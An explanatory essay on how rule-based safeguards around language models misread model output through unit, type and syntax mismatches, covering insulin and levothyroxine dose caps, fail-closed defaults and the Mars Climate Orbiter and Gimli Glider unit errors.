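# Interface specification errors between rule-based safeguards and language models

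## How a rule-based safeguard reads a language model's output

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers now connect these models to systems that can act on their output, such as insulin pumps, prescribing software, machine controllers and customer accounts. They often place a deterministic safeguard between the model and the action. This is a check written as fixed rules that always gives the same result for the same input. The simplest example is a dose cap, which compares the model's proposed dose with a maximum and blocks any dose above it.

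A rule-based safeguard makes a simple comparison between values, but a language model writes text, so someone has to agree on or assume what form the values take, what unit they are in and what they refer to. That agreement is the interface specification, and often nobody writes it down. If the model's output departs from it, the rule may still run and return a verdict, but on a different quantity from the one the model proposed.

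### Why developers put fixed rules around a model

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes that software agents reason about an organization's rules before acting, reports this as a limitation of its own method and recommends a deterministic layer wherever an application needs certainty. Models also misapply rules that are perfectly clear. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, put 230 consumer questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen to eight models, five times each. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the drug labels prohibit. (Five of the eight were open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the two newest ran with reasoning switched off, so these are not figures for the strongest systems of late 2026.)

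*Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for rules in code. The team built an offline diagnostic aid for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. They did not want it to answer dosing questions, such as how much gentamicin to give a 3 kg newborn, and they did not trust an instruction in the prompt to prevent this. So a screening program reads the clinician's text first and refuses dosing requests before the model starts. It made no errors on 21 test questions. They argue that a refusal in code is deterministic, testable, auditable and unaffected by retraining or replacing the model.

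Other developers reason the same way. Anthropic's hooks guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes fixed commands that users can have run at set points, so that certain actions happen whether or not the model chooses them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, because text from outsiders can mislead a model.

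All this is sensible, but the four virtues that Walusimbi and colleagues list are properties of the rule and don't extend to its input. Their own screen reads what a clinician types, so a new model doesn't affect it. When a safeguard reads the model's output instead, a new model may give doses in milligrams where the old one gave micrograms, and the unchanged rule then starts returning wrong verdicts.

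### From text to action: an insulin controller

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a system that gives each step between text and action its own symbol. People with type 1 diabetes cannot regulate their blood glucose and need insulin for life. A closed-loop system measures their glucose every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. Sarkar first trained a conventional controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good glucose levels in simulation. Sarkar then fine-tuned two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to reproduce the controller's doses and explain them.

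At each step, software turns the patient's recent readings, insulin and meals into a prompt. The model replies with a text *y* that contains a dose and a reason for it. A decoder *D* pulls out the number. *D* is an extractor, the code that turns a model's output into the values that the safeguard checks. A safety layer *S* then combines that number with the patient's state *s* and personal limits, and its result *u* is what the pump delivers:

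u = S(D(y), s)

*S* applies two main rules. If the dose would push active insulin (insulin already delivered and still working) above the patient's cap, *S* reduces the dose to fit. If glucose is near the low range and falling fast, for instance below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, *S* sets any extra dose to zero. A separate detector compares the dose with the model's explanation. If the two clash badly, the system discards the recommendation, drops to a low preset background rate and alerts a person. This is the system's default action when an earlier step fails.

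Sarkar's claim that the arrangement leaves the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations" is too strong, because the formula applies *S* to *D(y)* rather than to *y*, and *S* can apply its rules correctly to a number that *D* got wrong. The design offers a narrower protection that is still worth having. As long as *S* and the pump agree on the unit and the estimate of active insulin is sound, one misread dose cannot take the patient past the cap. A misread dose below the cap still goes through unchanged unless the conditions for the lockout are met.

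One of Sarkar's sample outputs shows how easily a decoder could extract the wrong dose. Glucose is 165 mg/dL and falling, 1.5 units from the last dose are still active, and the correct dose, 0.0, is in its own labelled field. The explanation below it mentions the glucose reading, the 1.5 active units and a snack of 10–15 grams, but not the zero dose. A decoder that searched the explanation for the first number followed by "units" would return 1.5. The lockout in Sarkar's example would not apply at 165 mg/dL, and another 1.5 units might well fit under the cap. The clash detector might catch the error because the text mentions a fast downward trend, but Sarkar's example of a clash is a massive dose, and this one is small.

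Sarkar does not explain how *D* works or report how often it errs. Sarkar tested the system only in simulation, on ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents with 100 randomized days each, and presents the work as pre-clinical. Among the adults, the LLaMA version kept glucose in the target range 73.5% of the time, against 69.1% for the reinforcement-learning controller, and the rate of catastrophic glucose values fell from 2.79% to 1.60%. These figures measure the whole chain, so they could hardly reveal how often *D* errs. A misread dose that stayed under the cap would appear as slightly worse control, if at all.

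Extractors in other systems range from strict to lenient. *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget* (2026), a study of when a model should stop and commit to an answer, uses a parser that accepts whole numbers, decimals, scientific notation and exact fractions, and rejects units or two numbers side by side. It rejects "1.5 units" but accepts "1.5", to which the next program then applies whatever unit it is built to expect. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more lenient simulator for a betting game in which models fold, call or raise. If a reply is not clean JSON, a common text format for labelled data, the simulator searches for the first JSON object anywhere in it. Missing or unsupported actions trigger a retry, and after 60 attempts the program stops with an error. But if an action is recognized and illegal at that moment,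 the simulator replaces it with a call, or with a fold if calling is illegal too, and continues the game. This default does no harm in a card game, but in a pump it would carry out an action the model never proposed.

Extraction can also be the step that fails most often. Kousar and colleagues wrote a checker that takes the drug, dose and timing from a question and applies rules from the drug labels. It could not parse 189 of the 230 questions, 162 of them because it could not work out the timing. Of the 38 questions it processed, it got 34.2% right. The checker read consumers' questions, which are probably messier than a model's replies, but its dosing rules were very clear.

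### What the author of a rule takes for granted

A rule such as "dose ≤ 200" does not state the assumptions it depends on. Its author has assumed a particular syntax, data type, unit, basis and set of names, and has also assumed that the input is complete and current. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

Syntax is the arrangement of characters that the extractor expects. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026), a DeepSeek model revising a machine-readable safety rule put its answer inside a markdown code block and added an extra pair of list brackets. A person would ignore both, but a program that expects a list of conditions would get a list inside a list.

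The data type matters because "1000" can be a number or a string of four characters. If the dose and the cap both arrive as strings, many programming languages compare them character by character, as in a dictionary. "1000" then comes before "200", so a dose of 1000 passes a cap of 200.

Developers can specify syntax and type by declaring a schema, a structure of fields and data types. They can enforce it with constrained decoding, in which the software rules out at each step any token (a word or part of one) that would break the declared format. Sarkar proposes this for a deployable version of the insulin controller. The result is schema validity, meaning that the output matches the declared structure. Schema validity does not guarantee value correctness, meaning that the fields contain the right values. A field that reads "dose: 1.5" is valid even if 1.5 is the amount of insulin left over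 from the previous dose. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) acknowledges this gap in a system where a model explains incidents to an operator. A safe template replaces any reply that breaks one of six rules. One rule requires every number in the reply to appear among the facts of the incident, but it does not test whether the model used the number in its proper role.

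A safeguard can also misread units. Sarkar's reinforcement-learning controller sets a rate in units per hour, while the language models' sample replies give doses in units. Readings arrive every five minutes. If software mistook a dose of 1.5 units for an hourly rate and ran it for one five-minute step, the patient would receive 0.125 units, a twelfth of what the model proposed. Mistaking an hourly rate for a dose would deliver an hour's insulin at once. The unit label would expose either error, provided the extractor keeps it.

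Even with the right unit, a number is ambiguous unless it is specified as per dose or per day, and as per kilogram or in total. Kousar and colleagues report that when someone asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, GPT-4o-mini approved because the total matched the daily maximum of 4,000 mg. Each dose was twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. A fixed rule that checks only daily totals would make the same mistake. A rule can also misread a dose based on body weight. For a 30 kg child, 10 mg per kilogram is 300 mg, but a rule that caps the total at 250 mg would allow it if it read only the "10".

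Drug names in the model's output also have to match those in the safeguard's table of limits. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, but a table that lists only acetaminophen, the American name, returns nothing for paracetamol. A brand name can be too coarse because its products may have different limits. The label limit for Tylenol is 3,250 mg a day for the regular strength and 3,000 mg for the extra strength.

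The input can also be incomplete. One questioner in the same collection wanted to take another 500 mg because the first 500 mg had not worked well enough, but did not say when the first dose was. Without that time, nobody can check the interval between doses, and a rule that treats a missing time as "long ago" will approve the second dose. The checker that Kousar and colleagues wrote can instead abstain, returning "ambiguous" when the input does not support a verdict.

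The last assumption concerns the state of the world outside the text. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a rule system for agents that handle orders and refunds, is based on the observation that a well-formed action may still be forbidden because of records that the model's output does not contain. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) formalize this in a short proof in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*. Suppose the command is "set machine speed to 100 RPM" and the machine has a light curtain, a beam that detects a person reaching in. The check should allow the command when the beam is clear and deny it when the beam is blocked. A deterministic check that receives only the command returns the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Randomness does not help, because a check that allows the command with probability q is right with probability q when the beam is clear and 1 − q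 when it is blocked, so on average it still gets exactly one of the two cases right.

The remedy is to give the final check the machine's state from a trusted source. When Taukoor and colleagues gave a simple rule program that state, it judged all 15 of their paired test cases correctly, though it applied the same rules that had defined the correct answers. The test also used only clean, current state values.

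### Silent and loud failures

Levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone, is dosed in micrograms. Suppose a clinic caps it at 200 micrograms a day and makes the cap a hard limit, which no user can override. The extractor takes the first number written in digits in the model's output and drops the unit. The rule then blocks any number above the stored cap.

| Model's output | Stored cap | Number compared | Verdict | Correct verdict |
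|---|---|---|---|---|
| "100 micrograms" | 200 | 100 | allow | allow |
| "0.1 mg" | 200 | 0.1 | allow | allow |
| "1 mg" | 200 | 1 | allow | block (1,000 micrograms) |
| "100 micrograms" | 0.2 (the same cap in mg) | 100 | block | allow |
| "one hundred micrograms" | 200 | none | default decides | allow |

The verdict in the "0.1 mg" row is right only by luck. A tester who tried that row and the first would wrongly conclude that the safeguard handles both units.

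The "1 mg" row is a silent failure: a wrong result delivered with no signal that anything went wrong. Blocking a safe 100 micrograms is a loud failure, one that announces itself by an error, a block or a stop. The distinction comes from the study of dependable computing, where Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate signaled from unsignaled failures. They add that a detecting mechanism can itself fail in two ways, by missing a real failure or by raising a false alarm. A dose cap is such a mechanism, and the two wrong verdicts in the table are one of each. (Their own phrase "silent failure" means something else, a component that stops delivering any output.)

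The extractor and the rule both worked as specified. The fault was in the specification, and the same taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues lists "unwarranted assumptions" among the faults a specification can contain. They note that people may recognize such a fault only after the failure, for instance from its consequences. A blocked prescription leads an annoyed clinician to ask why, but the "1 mg" case may result in a patient receiving five times the permitted dose.

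The remaining case is a dose written in words, which yields no number. The designer must decide whether a safeguard that cannot complete its check should fail open, letting the action through, or fail closed, stopping it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic argument for failing closed under the name of fail-safe defaults, the principle that a system should refuse access unless some condition explicitly permits it. The paper argues that this tends to make mistakes easier to detect. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that lists what to exclude tends to allow access, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

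The argument applies to dose caps with two reservations. First, stopping is not always safe. A person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin, which is presumably why Sarkar's fallback is a low background rate with an alert rather than a halted pump. Second, and more important for unit errors, a default applies only when the check cannot be completed. With "1 mg", the extractor finds a number and the rule compares it with 200, so the check completes and the dose passes under both fail-closed and fail-open designs.

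## What can be worked out in advance: which unit errors a limit catches

The "1 mg" dose got past a cap of 200 because the rule compared only the number 1 with the cap. The largest overdose that can get through this way depends only on the limit and the conversion factor between the two units, so a designer can calculate it before building anything.

### A cap and a conversion factor

Let q be the true amount in the rule's unit, and let k be the number of rule units in one of the model's units. The rule then receives the number q/k. For example, if the model writes milligrams and the rule uses micrograms, k is 1,000, and the rule receives a true dose of 1,000 micrograms as 1.

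A cap L allows the action when q/k ≤ L, or equivalently when q ≤ kL, so the mismatch in effect moves the cap from L to kL. For levothyroxine, a cap of 200 micrograms becomes 200,000 micrograms, or 200 mg.

When k is above 1, unsafe amounts between L and kL pass silently. When k is below 1, the rule blocks safe amounts between kL and L. For example, a rule in milligrams that receives micrograms has k = 0.001, so its cap of 0.2 mg works as a cap of 0.2 micrograms. This blocks every real levothyroxine prescription, so somebody would probably fix the error on the first day.

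The second failure is easy to notice only if the safeguard refuses the dose. Sarkar's safety layer for insulin instead clips an excessive dose to the largest amount it permits. If the levothyroxine safeguard did the same and the model proposed 100 micrograms, the rule would read this as 100 mg and clip it to the cap of 0.2 mg. The patient would get 200 micrograms, twice the proposed dose, with no refusal to alert anyone.

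### Adding a lower limit

When k is above 1, the rule reads numbers that are too small, which a cap does not detect. Adding a lower limit l, so that the rule allows only numbers from l to L, can catch these errors.

A range with lower limit l and upper limit L always catches a safe amount in the wrong unit if the conversion factor exceeds L/l. A safe amount lies between l and L, so the rule reads a number between l/k and L/k. If k > L/l, then L/k is less than l, and the rule blocks every such number because it falls below the lower limit. If k is below 1, the error makes the numbers larger instead, and the rule blocks all of them when 1/k > L/l.

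The US Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Levo-T, a brand of levothyroxine, gives the figures needed to try this. Clinicians adjust an adult's dose in steps of 12.5 to 25 micrograms, and patients seldom need more than 200 micrograms a day. A clinic might therefore allow 12.5 to 200 micrograms, a ratio of 16. The factor of 1,000 between milligrams and micrograms is far larger, so the range blocks "0.1 mg", which passed the plain cap by luck. Blocking this correct dose is useful because the first ordinary prescription in milligrams exposes the mismatch.

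The guarantee covers only safe amounts. When the units are mismatched, the range allows true amounts from kl to kL, here 12.5 to 200 mg. It blocks the "1 mg" overdose but would allow "25 mg".

Errors of a smaller factor are harder to catch. Pounds and kilograms differ by a factor of 2.2, and confusing them changes the dose because the full replacement dose for adults is 1.6 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. An adult who weighs 50 kg, or 110 pounds, should get 80 micrograms. Software that takes the 110 for kilograms proposes 176, which is inside the range. Here the rule reads the dose correctly and the dose itself is wrong, but the arithmetic is the same, because a number that is off by a fixed factor is checked against a fixed range. The range catches the error only in people heavier than about 57 kg. If the software treats kilograms as pounds instead, a 70 kg adult gets 51 micrograms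 rather than 112, and the range would hardly ever catch that in an adult.

| Range allowed (micrograms a day) | Ratio | Error | Factor | When the range blocks the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 to 200 | 16 | milligrams for micrograms | 1,000 | always |
| 12.5 to 200 | 16 | weekly total for daily dose | 7 | correct dose above about 29 |
| 12.5 to 200 | 16 | pounds for kilograms | 2.2 | correct dose above about 91 |
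| 12.5 to 300 | 24 | pounds for kilograms | 2.2 | correct dose above about 136 |
| 75 to 125 | 1.7 | pounds for kilograms | 2.2 | always |

A clinic could have good reason to choose the wider range, since Levo-T comes in a 300 microgram tablet. But that dose can do harm. *Levothyroxine Prescription Error* (Valentine, Kramer and colleagues, 2023) describes a 26-year-old woman who developed tremors, lethargy and diarrhea after a mistaken prescription of 300 micrograms a day for a month and a half. A cap of 300 micrograms would have allowed that prescription, which a cap of 200 would have blocked.

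Another option is to check the weight before using it. *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, an account of prescribing software at a children's hospital, discusses alerts for very low and very high weights as a guard against this mix-up. But the hospital treats many children whose illnesses keep them very light, and a growing number who are obese. Alerts strict enough to catch weights entered in pounds would often fire on correct weights, and staff would learn to ignore them.

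The last row of the table uses the patient's history. Someone who takes 100 micrograms, and whose clinician changes the dose by at most 25, should next receive between 75 and 125. That range is narrow enough to catch an error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction. The check requires a correct earlier dose, so it doesn't work for a first prescription.

### The right number with the wrong label

A model can also write the correct number with the wrong unit, such as "100 mg" instead of "100 micrograms". If the extractor drops the unit, the rule treats 100 as micrograms and allows it. If the dispensing system then uses the unit the model wrote, the patient gets 1,000 times the intended dose.

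No choice of l and L prevents this. Both phrases reach the rule as the number 100, so any range that allows the correct one allows the other.

People make the same mistake in print. A journal's correction to an article about levothyroxine absorption fixes units that were a million times too large, changing "800 g" to "800 µg" and "300-450 g" to "300-450 µg".

What happens to the patient depends on how the rule and the dispensing system handle the unit label. If both discard it and assume micrograms, the patient gets the right dose by luck. If the extractor keeps the label and converts the dose to micrograms, the rule compares 100,000 with 200 and blocks the dose. The patient is in danger if the rule discards the label but the dispensing system uses it, and separate tests of the two could easily miss this combination. Tablets present a physical obstacle, since 100 mg would take more than 330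 of the largest Levo-T tablets and a pharmacist would surely ask questions. A machine that infuses a liquid may have no such obstacle.

### A number with no unit

Sometimes the text contains no label for the extractor to keep. Blood glucose shows how serious that can be. Americans measure it in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), and Europeans mostly in millimoles per liter (mmol/L). One mmol/L of glucose is 18 mg/dL, as the FDA explained in a 2006 article. (The factor depends on the substance. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives 11.312 for creatinine, so software that knows both units still has to know what the laboratory measured.)

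A blood glucose reading of 30 with no unit could be dangerously low or dangerously high. If it is in mg/dL, the person needs sugar at once, but if it is in mmol/L, it equals 540 mg/dL and sugar would make it worse. The meter in ManualsLib's *Technical Information*, an online copy of a manufacturer's manual, measures from 10 to 600 mg/dL, or 0.6 to 33.3 mmol/L, so any number from 10 to 33.3 with no unit could be in either.

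A range of plausible values can show which unit an ordinary reading is in. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, cleaned 6.34 billion laboratory results from American cancer patients, of which about 7% had no unit. Their software fills in a missing unit if the value then falls within a plausible range for that test. For glucose the range is 40 to 400 mg/dL, so the highest plausible value is 10 times the lowest. A glucose level in mg/dL is about 18 times the same level in mmol/L. Because 18 is more than 10, no number can be plausible in both units.

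A glucose reading of 30 falls outside the range in either unit, because 30 mg/dL is too low and 30 mmol/L (540 mg/dL) is too high. The method therefore works for ordinary readings but fails for some emergencies. For other tests, two corrections of the same record can both look plausible, and the software chooses the one closer to the median. That seems reasonable for research on millions of people, but for one person about to inject insulin, it means assuming that the person is typical.

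Researchers make such guesses with smaller datasets too. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* treats a recorded glucose of 45 as 4.5 mmol/L with the decimal point missing, which is a normal 81 mg/dL. If the entry meant 45 mg/dL, it would be a low that needs treatment. The researchers could look for a pattern across many records, but a safeguard often has only one reading to check.

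A better guessing method would not remove the difficulty, and the light-curtain proof by Taukoor and colleagues shows why. In the general form of the proof, σ(c, s) is the correct verdict on command c when the machine is in state s. They call safety "text-identifiable" if σ(c, s₁) = σ(c, s₂) for every command c and every pair of states s₁ and s₂, meaning that the command alone determines the verdict.

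If safety is not text-identifiable, no function f(c) of the command alone is right in every state. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to both a three-line rule and the largest language model.

Taukoor and colleagues prove their result for machine states and do not apply it to units, but it extends to units by substitution. Let c be a request to give insulin for a glucose of "30", and let s be the unit of the measurement. The correct verdict is "deny" if the unit is mg/dL and "allow" if it is mmol/L and the dose is suitable. No function of the request alone can give the correct verdict in both cases. The wrong-label case has the same structure, except that the text contained a label and the extractor discarded it.

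The second proposition limits what a trial can show. When cases share one command, a deterministic check that sees only the text gives the same verdict on all of them, so it is right only as often as that verdict is correct. A safeguard that assumes mg/dL would therefore treat every "30" correctly in a trial at an American hospital, then start failing when the developer sold it in Europe, even though the code had not changed.

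The proof applies only if both states can occur. If every glucose source uses mg/dL, a reading of 30 is unambiguously low. This is hard to guarantee because a meter's unit can change. The FDA's 2006 article mentions people who changed the unit by accident while setting the date or replacing the battery, and meters that switched units after a fall. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Roche Diabetes Care, Inc., AccuChek Guide Meter* (2024) reports that some meters could show mmol/L instead of mg/dL. A user who overlooked the unit would think their glucose was about 18 times lower than it was, and might keep eating sugar to treat low blood sugar they did not have.

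The FDA's *Risks of Using TRUE METRIX Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems by Trividia Health* (2026) describes a recall involving meters designed to show the same code, E-5, for glucose above 600 mg/dL and for a faulty test strip. Someone with very high glucose may waste time on the strip, and someone with low glucose and a bad strip may treat for high glucose. By January 16, 2026, the manufacturer had reported 114 serious injuries and one death associated with the problem. In the interim, the FDA advises anyone who sees the code and has symptoms of low or high glucose to contact their health care provider immediately; the symptoms and the provider supply information that the code lacks.

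The proof covers checks that must either allow or deny. Taukoor and colleagues recommend a third answer, "defer", which passes the decision to a check that has the missing information. Deferring avoids a wrong verdict, but the system still has to do something while it waits for the decision.

### When stopping is the better default

Let p be the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, H the loss from that harm, and S the expected loss from stopping. The system should fail closed when pH > S.

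Medicine has long had a version of this rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's model for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Under this model, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

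For a safeguard, "the patient has the disease" becomes "the proposed action is right", and "treat" becomes "let it through". If p is the probability that the action is wrong, letting it through gains B with probability 1 − p and loses H with probability p, so stopping it is better when pH > (1 − p)B. The right-hand side is S, because stopping loses the benefit B only when the action was right. Solving for p gives p > 1/(1 + H/B). If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right dose does good, the system should stop the action once the chance of error exceeds 1%.

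Levothyroxine is an easy case because holding a prescription for a day to ask which unit the prescriber meant does very little harm. A dose change takes four to six weeks to reach its full effect, and the FDA label lets clinicians withhold the drug for a week if heart symptoms worsen. The threshold model also assumes that the doctor can get no further information, but here a phone call would usually answer the question.

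Insulin is harder, as a recent insulin pump fault illustrates. The software in Tandem's t:slim X2 measures the current through the pump's speaker. If a reading falls outside a preset range, the pump declares a malfunction, stops all insulin and disconnects from the glucose sensor and the phone app, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025). Bad wiring in some speakers was triggering these malfunctions. The company counted 700 adverse events and 59 injuries, with no deaths. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* puts the problem in the agency's most serious category.

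This is a deterministic range check that fails closed, and it looks like a poor design because a broken speaker hardly changes the chance that the next insulin dose is wrong, while stopping all insulin can put the user in hospital. The best argument for stopping is that a pump with no speaker cannot sound an alarm about a later danger. But there are less harmful ways to deal with that, such as the persistent vibration alerts in Tandem's planned update, which is also meant to detect failing speakers earlier.

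Suppose an insulin controller receives a glucose reading of 30 without a unit. A large dose could kill someone at 30 mg/dL, and a long stop would harm someone at 30 mmol/L (540 mg/dL). The two-way condition leaves out a third option, the low background rate with an alert that Sarkar uses as a fallback. A designer can estimate its expected harm in the same way and choose the option with the least. The background rate suits neither patient, but both could probably tolerate it for the few minutes a second measurement takes, provided the alert gets someone to take one.

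*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) makes a related argument about guards for language models that control a car in a driving task. It points out that a guard that only monitors has an implicit policy of stopping. The paper instead trains the monitor and the fallback together, so that the guard steps in while the fallback can still prevent a failure. Timing also matters with insulin, because an injected dose can take hours to absorb and clear, and no fallback can remove it.

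All of these decisions depend on p, which cannot be derived. The arithmetic shows that "1 mg" passes a cap of 200 micrograms, but not how often a model writes milligrams for a rule that expects micrograms. Bare numbers are common in medical records. Besides the 7% of laboratory results without a unit, *A semi-supervised approach for rapidly creating clinical biomarker phenotypes* reports that one English supplier of patient records to UK Biobank, a large health study, sends a single value and no unit. These findings don't show how often people or software assume the wrong unit, or how often a language model omits one. The injury counts do not give a rate either, since calculating one from the 114 injuries caused by an ambiguous code requires the number of times the code appeared. Counts based on complaints will also miss many silent failures, because someone has to notice an error before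 reporting it.

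## Engineering accidents: wrong units and mismatched interfaces

Accident reports show, sometimes minute by minute, how a wrong unit or a mismatched interface got past competent engineers, what signs of trouble the engineers had, and why they did not act on them. The reports cannot supply p, the chance that a proposed action is wrong. None of the systems below contained a language model, but in each of them one component depended on a false assumption about what another would send.

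### Mars Climate Orbiter (1999)

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals for a later lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array built up momentum in the wheels, so the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path. To allow for this, the navigators took the size of each push from a file that SM_FORCES, a program on the ground, produced after the firing.

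The file recorded impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The Software Interface Specification required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so SM_FORCES recorded a push of 4.45 newton-seconds as 1, and the navigation software read that as 1 newton-second. As NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains, the navigators' model therefore included less than a quarter of each push.

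Unlike many interface specifications, this one was written down and covered both the format and the units, but the people who wrote and tested SM_FORCES did not use it properly. NASA's board also found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end. Such a test would have run a known thruster firing through both programs and compared the result with the right answer, which would probably have revealed the error, a factor of 4.45.

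The file also had format errors. For the first four months of the flight, these errors and incorrect data about the spacecraft's orientation made the file unusable, so the navigators had to rely on e-mails from the contractor to learn when firings were happening, and estimated the pushes themselves. A format error of this kind is hard to miss because somebody has to repair it before work can go on. Engineers fixed the format, and in April 1999 the navigators began to use the file, which now had a valid format but still gave values in the wrong unit. The board thought the early trouble with the file also delayed the discovery of the unit error.

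Within a week the navigators could see that the file understated the thrusters' pushes, but they could not easily tell by how much. They tracked the orbiter by Doppler shift, which measures only motion toward or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The orbiter's own software calculated the velocity changes from these pushes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

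The navigators also didn't know how often the thrusters would fire. Planners had intended to flip the spacecraft 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect of sunlight, but later dropped the flip without telling the navigators, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. When the figures didn't match, the team discussed it by e-mail instead of filing a formal anomaly report, and never resolved the discrepancy.

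On September 15, 1999, the orbiter made a course correction that should have brought it to 226 km above Mars at its first closest approach. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km. About an hour before the engine burn to enter orbit, better tracking data gave a figure as low as 110 km. The orbiter could survive down to about 80 km. The team had discussed one more correction but had not prepared it, and there was no longer time. On September 23, the orbiter's signal disappeared 49 seconds early as it passed behind Mars, and never returned. Six days later, the engineers found the unit error. The corrected figures put the closest approach at 57 km.

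NASA's board named the failure to use metric units as the root cause and listed eight contributing causes. Two concern the error directly: nobody detected the faulty model of the velocity changes, and the project's verification did not adequately cover ground software. The rest concern people and organization. The navigators did not know the spacecraft well, and there were too few of them because the same operation was running three Mars missions at once. Training, communication and the handover from development to operations were poor, and nobody made the last course correction. In its second report, the board added that the program had accepted significant cuts in money and staff without the discipline needed to make up for them (NASA, 2000).

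The thruster file was a data feed rather than a safeguard, since it did not permit or forbid anything. But a safeguard further along would probably not have saved the mission. A fixed rule that cancelled the burn whenever the estimated altitude was below 80 km would have allowed it, because every estimate the navigators had was above 80 km. Checking the unit label at that point would not have helped either, because the estimate and the limit were both in kilometers. The unit error had happened several calculations earlier. The same problem arises when software calculates a dose from a weight in the wrong unit, because the dose itself has the correct unit label by the time it is checked against the cap.

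A unit error can be harder to detect with a dose cap than it was with the orbiter. SM_FORCES made the same error in the same direction for months, and the tracking data repeatedly conflicted with its output. A dose cap checks a single number, and there may be no sign of a mistake until the patient falls ill. A language model may also use milligrams in one reply and micrograms in the next, which leaves no steady pattern for anyone to notice.

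### The Gimli Glider (1983)

On July 23, 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel on its way from Montreal to Edmonton. The captain, a skilled glider pilot, landed it without engines at a disused military base in Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely.

This case is closer to a failed safeguard, because the error was in a check. The plane's fuel gauges had gone blank, so mechanics and pilots in Montreal measured the fuel by hand. They read its depth in centimeters from measuring sticks under the wings, used a table to convert the depth to liters, and multiplied by a conversion factor to get the weight. The 767 worked in kilograms, while most of the airline's planes still used pounds. The fueller supplied the usual factor of 1.77, which gives pounds, instead of the factor of about 0.8 that gives kilograms.

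Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, reconstructed the sum that the crew and mechanics probably did:

| Step | As calculated in Montreal | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel on board | 7,682 liters | 7,682 liters |
| Weight of that fuel | 13,597 "kilograms" (really pounds) | 6,180 kg |
| Shortfall from the required 22,300 kg | 8,703 "kilograms" | 16,120 kg |
| Fuel to add | 4,916 liters | 20,036 liters |

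The fueller rounded the answer up to 5,000 liters, a quarter of what the plane needed.

A fuel check sets a lower limit, so the plane may leave only if the number is at least 22,300. When the number is in pounds, the limit becomes 22,300 pounds, or about 10,100 kg. The same arithmetic turned a cap of 200 micrograms into one of 200 mg, but here the error lowered a minimum.

People checked the result repeatedly. In Montreal, the captain checked the arithmetic with a circular slide rule and correctly found no error. In Ottawa, mechanics measured the tanks again and found 11,430 liters. The captain multiplied by 1.78, the factor supplied there, and got just over 20,000, about what the crew expected to have left after the first leg, so nobody worried. These checks could have caught a multiplication error, but they could not reveal that the conversion factor was wrong because they all used the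 same kind of factor.

There were signs that the factor, 1.77, was wrong. People in the industry called it "specific gravity," which means density relative to water. Jet fuel with a specific gravity of 1.77 would sink in water, but jet fuel floats. The pilots' manual gave 0.80 and an instruction to divide pounds by 2.2 to get kilograms. One mechanic suspected that the answer needed to be roughly halved, but ran out of paper and left the others to finish. In Edmonton that morning, a different crew had done the calculation correctly because its captain and fueller knew the right factor. If the fueller in Montreal had said "1.77 pounds per liter," the unit of the answer would have been clear. Some programming languages can now check units automatically.

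Lockwood called the popular explanation, a metric mix-up, "simplistic and inaccurate." The airline also had a rule, unrelated to units, that should have kept the plane on the ground. Its minimum equipment list prohibited flying with all the fuel gauges blank. The captain consulted the list and saw the problem. But after a misunderstanding with the pilot who had brought the plane to Montreal, the captain believed the plane had already been flying this way and that the maintenance department could authorize exceptions. So a rule meant as a hard limit worked as a soft limit, one that a user may override.

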